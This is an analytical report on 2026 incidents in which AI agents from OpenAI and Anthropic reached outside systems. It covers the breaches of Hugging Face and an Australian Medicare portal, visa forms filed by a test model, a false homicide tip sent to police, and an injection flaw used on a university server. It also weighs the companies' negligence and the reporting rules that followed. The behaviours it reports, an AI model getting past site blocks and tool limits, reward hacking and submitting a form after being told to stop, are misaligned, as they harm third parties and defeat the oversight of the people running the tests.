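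On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work under such an arrangement. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes the terms, which are much better than those METR and Redwood had at OpenAI in the summer.

| | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Three, from METR and Redwood | Six, from METR |
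| Time | Six days | Ongoing |
| Access | Selected transcripts and answers from staff | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
| Off limits | The company's safeguards, its own investigation and the causes in training | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
| Control over publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories |

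METR can also object publicly if it thinks a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. Those in the lowest of its three tiers work on narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. A company could therefore truthfully say that it had independent evaluators even if it controlled everything they published.

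Reuters reported the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. METR wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff. These could be more valuable than access to any database, because an employee whose email to an executive had gone nowhere could tell a reviewer without going to a newspaper.

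Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. One big difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike banks, choose who examines them. Anthropic's evaluators may not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. This rule removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still want to be invited back, as the researchers who investigated the July attack acknowledged.

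Embedded evaluators might have helped at OpenAI in early July. OpenAI's own staff failed to connect the June and July alerts, but an outsider with access to the records of both could have done so. It is uncertain whether six people could do this reliably, given that the two companies were reviewing tens of thousands of odd episodes by September.

### Altman's case for accepting some harm

Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and evaluators but disagreed about how much harm to accept. The New Republic's *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?* quotes him as telling Politico in early October that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". In his narrower Vanity Fair remark about hacks, he said that society would have to accept some serious cyber incidents caused by open-source models in return for the freedom those models offer, according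 to Infobae's *Hace cosas que no entendemos y no sabemos cómo detenerla* (2026). He did not defend what OpenAI's own agents had done in either remark.

The best version of Altman's argument is that a rule strict enough to prevent every hack and scam would leave the strongest models with a few companies or officials, who would decide what everyone else could do with them. Earlier in the year, he told editors in India that concentrating AI in one company or country, "even in the name of safety", would be disastrous, according to Forbes India's *Sam Altman On Future Of AI Models India And Democratizing Power*. He would rather release models early, while they are imperfect, so that people can get used to them. Some will abuse them, but he expects the good uses to far outweigh the bad. He compares this to aviation, which still has accidents despite strict regulation.

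Exame's *Altman diz que o mundo deve aceitar 'coisas ruins' da IA* (2026) reports that Altman rejects "truly catastrophic" risks, such as a serious loss of control over AI. He supports standards that models must meet before release, openness about incidents, and a liability regime. He would not require licences for models a generation or two behind the frontier.

Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, replied that he did not accept a handful of technology oligarchs making this decision for everybody. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, accused Altman of asking the public to bear the consequences so that others could become rich and powerful. Digi24's *Sam Altman spune că lumea trebuie să accepte și „lucruri rele”* relays both replies from The Guardian. The New Republic objects that AI executives have a financial interest in deciding which harms are acceptable. That interest is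 a good reason to have someone else decide, though it doesn't make Altman's judgment about harms and benefits wrong.

Altman's argument works reasonably well for misuse, where a tool that helps millions of people also helps some criminals. It fits the incidents of 2026 poorly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which gave nobody wider access to AI, and isolating the test machines better would not have reduced anyone's access. Altman could reply that companies must run dangerous tests before they can release models safely, so occasional accidents are an indirect consequence of providing access. That would justify only the risk that remains after companies take sensible precautions.

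The aviation comparison is also less helpful to him in some ways. Passengers choose to fly, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Airlines can also be liable for crashes, and public investigators look into the causes.

### What the companies could have foreseen

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto mentions two ways to read the year's hacks, as autonomous behavior by an uncontrollable technology or as "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". Both could be true, because developers who can't predict what a technology will do have more reason to secure it.

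A negligence claim generally requires that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that happened, but not its exact details. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that about 700 agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a scoring program, but it could foresee that models with reduced safeguards, told to attack software, might attack outsiders if they escaped. Biden's 2023 order had already asked developers to report any tests of their models' hacking ability. By July 5, 2026, OpenAI had also seen its agents reach the internet against its rules and take control of one of the company's own services.

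The case against Anthropic, Meta and Google is weaker here. There is no public evidence that any of them had similar alerts before their models entered outside systems, and Anthropic believed its tests were offline. But misconfiguring a network is a common mistake, and the danger is obvious when a test involves telling a model to break into whatever it finds.

### What ordinary care would have required

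NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten practices in October, so those practices are a poor measure of what was reasonable in the spring and summer. The companies could say that there was no standard for containing agents and that their rivals took similar risks.

American courts have long been wary of that defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most operators did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

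Hand later expressed the idea as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Anthropic's review found about 0.43 breaches per 10,000 test runs. If each breach cost its victim $50,000 to clean up (an invented figure), the expected loss would be about $21,000 per 10,000 runs. A few minutes spent checking the internet connection would have cost far less. Even at $500 per breach, the expected loss would be about $210, and the check would probably still be worth making.

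OpenAI's decision to resume testing on July 7 is harder to judge. A longer pause would have cost the company significant money, but the risk was no longer speculative, because agents had already got around the company's limits more than once. A careful company would probably have kept testing paused until it understood why, or at least resumed with its reasoning monitor switched on.

A longer pause would also have prevented the attack, at least in July, so the decision led fairly directly to the breach. OpenAI might argue that the agents' own choices broke the causal link, as a stranger's crime sometimes does in tort law. That argument seems weak because the company was deliberately testing whether its agents could hack.

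### What harm followed

Damage is the hardest element of negligence to prove. Amodei wrote that in the Hugging Face incident "no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal". He had no obvious motive to understate the harm, since he was using the incident to argue for a slowdown.

Hugging Face still had to investigate the intrusion, replace its credentials and find out what the agents had taken. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents had also reached the environment of a third party, a customer of Modal Labs. These losses are real, but many are purely economic, which makes damages harder to win.

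The total may be much larger. In early October, Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reported that OpenAI had disclosed unauthorized intrusions or damage at more than 100 organizations and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data to establish the full extent. The article attributes the activity to agents "built on [OpenAI's] platform", which might include agents run by customers. It also counts intrusions together with damage, so it doesn't show how many organizations suffered damage. One intrusion involved an Australian health database, and OpenAI has apologized to Australia for it.

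### The companies' defence

The companies' best defense is that they were dealing with something new and told the public about it. Before July 2026, nobody had publicly described a thousand supposedly separate agents organizing themselves into an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic then published detailed, embarrassing accounts that now supply much of the case against them. Companies will disclose less if disclosure leads to lawsuits and silence goes unpunished. US federal courts address a related problem by generally barring plaintiffs from using a defendant's later repairs to prove negligence, but that protection usually doesn't cover a report explaining what went wrong.

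The agents' behavior was most of what was new, but the failures around them were familiar: nobody had checked a network connection, an alert did not reach the right people, and a test was restarted before anyone understood the problem. Quick disclosure can limit the damage, but it cannot make up for a lack of care beforehand. The companies' record on disclosure is also mixed, because Google and OpenAI each confirmed an incident only after journalists found out about it.

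The open connection in Irregular's tests can fairly be called careless, and Irregular and its clients share the blame. OpenAI's restart on July 7 comes closest to legal negligence, but a plaintiff's main difficulty would be showing a loss that a court would compensate. Calling the whole industry negligent goes too far, because Meta has published too little for outsiders to judge.

### The FTC inquiry and the courts

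The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has opened an inquiry into AI developers, though an inquiry doesn't establish that a company broke the law. The agency doesn't have to prove negligence, because its founding statute prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A case could therefore depend on what a company told its customers about its safeguards. A practice counts as unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh, so an unfairness case, like a negligence claim, would raise the question of damage.

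According to Digi24, in the week before Altman's Politico interview appeared, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by third parties. The dispute goes beyond hacking, since The New Republic reports that the state attorney general's office has also alleged that OpenAI's products gave advice to mass shooters. The order Florida wants would protect people in the future but would not compensate Hugging Face or anyone else for past intrusions.

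Veja reported in October that the intrusions at Hugging Face and in Australia had led to threats of lawsuits against OpenAI. Such threats often end in private settlements. These could compensate the victim, but they would leave open whether a developer owes a duty of care to the strangers its agents reach, and the internal emails might never become public.

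## The Australian Medicare portal and the reporting duty Australia plans

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website for health statistics. The intrusion seems to have done little damage, but less than five months later the government announced that it would require developers to report such incidents.

### A question about skin medicines

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The federal agency Services Australia runs it for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model had trouble getting the figures and took unauthorized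 actions that gave it access to more than the public could see.

The site blocked the agent several times before the agent found a way in, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*. The agent then examined source code and reached internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. It could also write data to the internal server, so an investigator would have to determine what it had changed as well as what it had read.

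Australian officials say the portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims and personal information. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and the information it did obtain later became public, according to the Associated Press. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effect on privacy minor. The credentials are more worrying, because Services Australia had no reason to replace them until it knew the agent had seen them.

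OpenAI's models also accessed systems at Victoria's health department, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the national Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The company says the models did not access individual crime records, medical records or identifiable survey responses. These assurances come mainly from OpenAI, although the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation of the Medicare portal.

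In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked its model for a health statistic, whereas in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach and the Irregular incidents, the developers had told their models to hack something. An agent may break into a system when that looks like the easiest way to finish an ordinary task, so developers can't limit strict isolation and monitoring to hacking tests. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI said the model lacked the safeguards of its public products because it was for internal use only.

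### An email to a general inbox

OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August, when it reviewed older training and tests after the Hugging Face breach. On September 10 it emailed a publicly listed government address. Staff checked that inbox only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes the email as five paragraphs long and signed "Best", and cites a Guardian report that OpenAI used AI to help write it.

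The message took several days to reach Australia's cyber security centre. From there the news went to a minister and then to Albanese, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. This delay may be why some accounts say OpenAI notified the government in mid-September. Albanese told the public on September 23, during a visit to New York for the UN General Assembly.

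If OpenAI found the intrusion on August 15, it took 58 days to detect it and another 26 to report it. Those 26 days could have mattered a lot to the investigation, because if Services Australia kept its logs for the usual 90 days, its records of June 18 would have expired on September 16, six days after the email arrived.

OpenAI also had a much better opportunity to tell the government. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI knew about the intrusion by then, though Altman himself may not have.

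Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said that incident reports must be timely, complete and correctly addressed, and that OpenAI's fell short, according to The Insider, a Russian news site citing the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC). Some of the delay after September 10 was the government's fault, because its staff took days to pass on an email about a break-in. But a company of OpenAI's size could have telephoned the cyber security centre.

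### OpenAI's apology and evidence

OpenAI had wanted to finish its internal investigation before telling Australia. In *How we will do better for Australia*, dated September 28, 2026, the company apologized and wrote that it "should have handled our response better". Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

The owner of a breached system should be told before the investigation is finished, so that they can search their logs and change passwords. It is reasonable to hold back a public statement until then, because early accounts are often wrong. OpenAI also called the intrusion "a new kind of cyber incident", but notifying a system's owner of an intrusion is not new.

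The company had shown in the Hugging Face case that it could report a breach on the day it understood what its agents had done. But Hugging Face already knew about that breach, whereas Services Australia apparently did not know anything had happened. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but a company has less reason to hurry when the victim hasn't noticed anything.

OpenAI said it had tightened network restrictions and monitoring. It also promised technical support for the affected agencies and a task force with independent experts to recommend better ways for developers and governments to work together. Albanese responded that the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public.

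Altman declined to appear before the Australian parliament's inquiry into AI and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who gave evidence in Sydney on October 6. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon began by apologizing and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The company would now notify affected parties immediately and give them regular updates. It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and adding monitoring during training.

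Kwon described the breaches as accidental and "not super sophisticated". He presumably meant to reassure the politicians, but if the methods were simple, the portal should have stopped them and OpenAI should have noticed them before August.

He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Anthropic told the parliament the same, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, which notes that companies currently decide whether to disclose breaches. Their support is useful to the government, but it committed them to little in October, when no draft law specified what they would have to report or how fast. A company that already plans to disclose its incidents also has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same.

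### What the government accepted

The government commissioned a rapid review in September. The prime minister's department led it, with help from Services Australia and the government's main AI and cyber security bodies. These agencies knew the facts, but they were judging arrangements for which they were partly responsible. On November 10 the government published their 18 recommendations without the findings, so outsiders can't tell how critically the agencies assessed their own work.

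The government accepted all 18. On the same day, it announced a separate plan for a regulator and six legal duties, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The two documents cover similar topics but commit the government to different degrees.

| Measure | Where it comes from | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines | Review, recommendation 3 | The government has agreed to consider it |
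| Protections for people and companies that report incidents or near misses | Review, recommendation 4 | The government has agreed to explore options |
| Criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches, a "failure to prevent" offence, or both | Review, recommendation 8 | The government has agreed to consider options |
| Rapid notice of incidents to the government | Ministers' announcement | Planned law, no draft yet |
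| Independent evaluation of models | Ministers' announcement | Planned law, no draft yet |
| A regulator that can impose "significant penalties" | Ministers' announcement | Planned law, amounts not stated |

The other four planned duties are to maintain security controls during development and deployment, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, and respond to updated standards. The first could help developers detect incidents sooner if the government interprets "security controls" to include monitoring agents during training.

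None of this is law yet. Accepting a recommendation to consider something commits the government only to considering it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) states that the published review creates no new duty.

Other accounts were less careful, and so was Albanese. He told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, but recommendation 3 only asks the government to consider it. HeadTopics wrongly lists "the creation of a criminal offence" among the recommendations, and Rhein-Zeitung wrongly lists the regulator. Computertrends writes as if the companies already had a duty to report. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian, makes the opposite mistake.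 It says the government will "consider" the six duties, but ministers said they would legislate them.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Current Australian law may not cover what OpenAI did. In September, government sources told the ABC that a breach of existing law looked unlikely. The federal police later told the parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but the lack of an investigation doesn't establish that.

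The difficulty is intent, as it is under the main US hacking statute, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agent to break in. The proposed offence would avoid this problem. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence would apply if a company was responsible for developing a model, the model engaged in harmful conduct, and the company had failed to take "reasonable steps" to prevent the harm.

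The offence may not have covered the June intrusion. Prosecutors could point out that OpenAI let an experimental model reach the internet without the safeguards of its public products. Harm would be harder to show, because the agent read statistics that later became public. Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked whether the incident would have breached the new laws.

"Reasonable steps" would also need a definition. A court could look at what other developers do, but in the summer of 2026 several failed to contain their models.

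### Objections to the plan

HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* warns that the threat of prison for AI executives could discourage companies from building data centers in Australia. The government wants these investments, and OpenAI is involved in a very large data center on the outskirts of Sydney. The government says clear duties will build trust and attract investment, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

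The worry about investment is reasonable if Australia threatens to imprison executives, but the recommendation mentions only criminal penalties, which could be fines. The worry is a weak objection to a reporting duty, because sending a prompt notice costs almost nothing compared with building a data center, and two of the leading developers have said they would welcome the duty.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh has the opposite concern. He argues that AI companies are so rich that it is almost impossible to fine them enough, and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. He may be right about fines, since a penalty that would ruin a small firm might be a minor expense for OpenAI. But personal liability could make executives more cautious about what they put in writing, including in reports to the government.

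Piper Alderman identifies a gap in the ministers' announcement, which doesn't mention "limited use" protections. Australia already has these protections for ordinary hacks. They restrict how the government can use what a company tells its cyber agencies, so that the company can ask for help without giving a regulator evidence for a case against it. Recommendation 4 suggests similar protections for AI incidents, and according to HeadTopics, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties.

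This protection would partly conflict with the proposed offence. A greater threat of prosecution makes it riskier for a company's executives to admit early that a safeguard was missing. The government could reduce the conflict by protecting what a company says in a prompt report while still punishing it for concealing an incident. It would then have to decide how late a report can be before the company loses the protection.

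The scope of the duties is another problem, because they would apply to frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia. OpenAI does, but a developer with no Australian business might fall outside the law even though its agents can reach Australian websites. The government describes frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge and has not yet set a threshold. If the threshold depends on a model's measured abilities, an experimental model like the one in June might not qualify, because its developer may not have measured them yet.

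### When the duties could begin

The Australian government was already planning to legislate on AI when it learned of the intrusion in September 2026. By August, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton had promised national AI standards in *AI in Australia's interests*. Charlton said afterwards that the incident confirmed the government's priorities, but this is weak evidence because a minister would say so in any case.

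The evidence that a security incident shaped the reporting requirement is stronger for Australia's planned duty than for President Biden's 2023 order, which cited no security failure at an AI developer. The Australian government commissioned the review because of the incident, and it called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" on the day it announced the duty.

Reports differ on the timetable. In September the ABC reported that the government planned to introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. By November, Rhein-Zeitung was reporting that the bill would probably not reach parliament until early 2027. HeadTopics reported that the national standards were still due by the end of 2026 and would specify how companies must notify the government. These dates may refer to different documents, with the standards coming first and the law that makes them binding later.

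The government hasn't said how quickly a company would have to report. Burke argued that the time between the detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is right, even a report made within a few days would often come too late to stop others from using the same flaw, but the owner could still replace stolen credentials and save the logs.

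## Anthropic's visa applications and the White House demand of October 2026

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published an account of its models' unwanted actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The same day, a White House task force told AI companies that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional", but it named no penalty for companies that refused. The incidents were less serious than the AI agent's intrusion that led Australia's government to start work on a law.

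### Twenty visa applications

One of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas, the kind that tourists and students need, through a public form on the State Department's website. A department official counted 19 applications in August and one in May, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The department processed none of them, and the official said the model had not compromised any of the department's systems. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that the applications were incomplete.

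Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) doesn't name the State Department or any other organization. The company said the organizations had asked not to be named and that it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. One of its cases fits the visa forms. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. Hoefer treats this as the visa case, which is a reasonable inference.

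It is less clear when Anthropic filed most of the applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article on an opinion site, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. Aydogan gives no years, and most readers in October 2026 would have taken "August" to mean August 2026. PJ Media's dates would explain why the official listed August before May, but no other account confirms them.

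Anthropic told the State Department about the 19 forms on October 8, 2026. If PJ Media is right, that was more than 13 months after they were filed. If the forms date from August 2026, the delay was between 38 and 68 days. In that case, a model was filing forms on a live government website weeks after Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations. That would mean the company had tightened its hacking tests but left similar risks in its other tests.

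The official's assurance about the department's systems is probably correct, but it only rules out hacking. Anyone can type anything into a public form, so the model didn't need to break in. Visa officers depend on applicants telling the truth, and false applications could waste a lot of their time if they arrived in large numbers and looked complete, but there were only twenty of these, all incomplete, and they did no such damage.

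### A false tip about a homicide

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. On a page about one homicide, the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page described no suspect. It asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but left the name and contact fields blank.

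The website's filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* notes that officials did not explain why the filter flagged it. If the filter reacted to the empty contact fields, a tip with an invented name and phone number might have got through.

The tip was vague and anonymous, as real tips often are, so a detective would have had trouble recognizing it as fake. The police could have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist. They accepted that their own safeguards had limited the impact, but objected to an AI system presenting invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* calls the incident the first known case of a rogue AI apparently trying to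 give the authorities a bogus tip.

"Rogue" is a strong word for what happened. Anthropic's instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and the submission of "anything destructive", but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. A careful person would understand that inventing a witness to a killing is off limits anyway, but the model had arguably kept to the letter of its instructions. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though the company says further analysis may change its view.

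If that reading is right, much of the fault lies in the test's design. A model that visits random pages and tries out tasks on them will eventually submit a form that somebody takes seriously. Browsers generally use one type of request to load a page and another to submit a form. By blocking the second type, Anthropic could have prevented most submissions while still letting the model read almost any page.

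### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in its October report to what it calls persistence, meaning that a model that can't complete a task as given "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The most serious example involved Claude Mythos Preview and a university's public analysis tool. When the tool returned an error, the model took these steps:

1. It found a script on the university's server that would hand over any file on request.
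2. It used the script to copy files, including the script's own code.
3. In that code it found an injection flaw, which is a mistake that lets an outsider's input run as a command.
4. It used the flaw to run commands on the server and finish its calculations.

Claude Mythos 5 obtained public data that carries a fee in two cases. In one, a local government's property map sent every visitor's browser a settings file containing working access tokens, and the model used the tokens to query the map's server directly. In the other, an Anthropic researcher was using the model for work when the model discovered that a state agency's dashboard gave each visitor a token. The model used one to search the agency's database without paying.

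Several Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 5, also used free URL shorteners to get around a limit on the length of web addresses. Anthropic sets that limit on some of its tools to block attacks and other unwanted actions.

Persistence explains these cases well. It also explains the practice visa form if the model looked for the real form because the copy was gone. It doesn't explain the Philadelphia tip, because nothing had obstructed the model there, and it fits poorly with another test, in which Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before submitting a form. The model submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page, an ordinary mistake that training a model to give up more readily wouldn't correct.

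Anthropic's own training may be part of the cause. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company is removing or repairing training environments that reward models for working around the limits on their tools. If a task is impossible without a forbidden shortcut, reinforcement learning rewards a model only for taking it. Training will then favor such shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking, unless the developer detects and penalizes them.

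Anthropic has also cut off live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, and is extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. Its new detection and blocking tools blocked every case it had reported, but this was an easy test because the tools' designers presumably knew those cases.

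The company says the incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it disclosed in the summer. That seems fair for the forms and the URL shorteners, but the university case is closer to hacking. If a person ran commands on a university's server through a flaw in its code, only wanting to finish a calculation would be a weak excuse. Anthropic may have good grounds for its rating, such as how little the model did once it had access, but outsiders can't check it while the university remains unnamed.

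### The police complaint about delay

The Philadelphia police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports, citing the police statement, that Anthropic found the tip on September 28, told the department on October 7, and met with it the next day. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it.

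Anthropic took so long to find the tip partly because of the order in which it searched. It began in July with its cybersecurity tests, where it had reason to expect the most serious incidents, and then moved on to tests in which internet access was deliberate. In those, it looked first for incidents as serious as the summer's, found none, and then searched for milder ones. This order was sensible given the large backlog, but Anthropic should have been checking logs as they came in. A model's invented witness statement to the police is easy to recognize in a log, and a monitor that checked each form submission on the day it happened could have caught it in July.

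The other nine days are harder to excuse. In July, Anthropic had notified three breached organizations within about three days of completing its search. It stopped the test behind the Philadelphia tip and added a check for future tests, but it could have phoned the police at the same time.

The nine-day wait did no harm, because the tip was sitting in a spam folder. But Anthropic couldn't tell from its transcript whether a detective had read the tip, only that the model had submitted the form. A short message would have settled the question. A developer that waits because an incident looks minor is guessing about something only the recipient can know.

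Anthropic told the police on Wednesday, the State Department on Thursday, and the White House task force and the public on Friday. It was right to tell the affected parties first. The public learned some of the most important details from those parties. The police identified themselves, and a State Department official gave the number of visa applications.

### What the task force demanded

The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force led by Jay Clayton, was only days old when Anthropic contacted it. Its members include the federal officials responsible for consumer protection, personnel and defense technology, according to PJ Media. Its first action was the statement of October 9, which *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes as a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies.

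The task force gave its statement to Axios, and other outlets reported its contents. The demand, as reported, was broad and gave few details.

| | What the task force said | What a company would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | All AI companies | Whether a business that only uses another company's agents is included |
| What | Security incidents involving their models | How serious an incident must be, and whether near misses count |
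| To whom | Affected parties and the authorities | Which office to contact, and in what form |
| How fast | Immediately | Whether the time runs from the first suspicion or from a confirmed finding |
| What else | Repair harm, prevent a repeat, cooperate with law enforcement | Who decides whether a repair is sufficient |
| On what basis | National security | Which statute applies |
| Penalty | None stated | What happens to a company that stays silent |

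RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* adds that the task force would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or a lack of accountability. Clayton demanded that Anthropic immediately be fully transparent with everyone concerned, including the public, and expected it to make amends to those harmed.

The task force also described the incidents as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's staff intended the incidents. The word might still have worried the company's lawyers, because the government was also asking for cooperation with law enforcement.

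Anthropic had itself reported these incidents to the task force, about 11 days after finding the Philadelphia tip, and received a public rebuke as a result. A company that found a similar tip in its records and said nothing would have avoided that. To remove this incentive to stay silent, the government would need some way to find and punish companies that don't report such incidents.

### Why "not optional" is not yet a duty

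In the United States, an official's order binds a private company only if a statute or the Constitution gives the official the power to issue it. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. The Court ruled that he could not, because neither a law passed by Congress nor his constitutional powers allowed it. It ruled this way even though national security was a much more pressing concern in that case than in a dispute over visa forms.

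The administration could probably use the Defense Production Act, which Congress has not repealed and which President Biden used as the basis for his 2023 reporting requirement. A company that willfully refuses a lawful demand for information under the act risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The government would first have to invoke the act and tell companies what information to hand over. Neither Aydogan nor RMF24 mentions any such step in October.

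If a company discovered that one of its agents had filed a stray form, reported it three weeks later, and was prosecuted based on the October statement alone, it would very likely win. The prosecutor would have to tell a judge which provision the company had broken, and argue that a stray form is a security incident and that three weeks is not "immediately". The company would reply that the Constitution entitles it to fair notice of what the law requires.

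Knowingly giving a federal agency false information about a matter it handles is already a crime, but courts generally don't treat silence as concealment under that law unless another rule required disclosure. A company that sends a misleading report about an incident could therefore be in more legal trouble than one that sends nothing.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. It directs CISA to define by regulation who must report and which incidents count, and it lets the agency subpoena an operator that ignores its questions. The October demand has none of these provisions. However, the act was written for incidents that an operator suffers, not for those that a developer's agent causes on somebody else's computers.

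The demand could still influence companies in other ways. The Defense Department is a valuable customer, and it can make incident reports a condition of future contracts. The Federal Trade Commission already has an inquiry open into AI developers. Private lawsuits also add some pressure. The Pulse of NH reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. But people can't sue over an incident they don't know about, so litigation does little to replace a reporting duty.

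### The accord of September 29

Ten days before the task force's statement, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. According to The Pulse of NH, Trump called the agreement a "constitution" by which the companies would police themselves. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

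A government and a company can sign a binding contract, as they do whenever the government buys something. The document has to show that both meant to be bound, and each normally has to give something in return for the other's promise. A memorandum of understanding usually records only intentions, so describing the accord as one would add nothing to its legal force. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that he did not consider it a contract.

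The accord may have a legal effect by another route. If a developer advertised its audits under the accord and then skipped them, the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deceptive. This would work only if the promises were specific enough to break, and vagueness was already a problem with the voluntary commitments of 2023.

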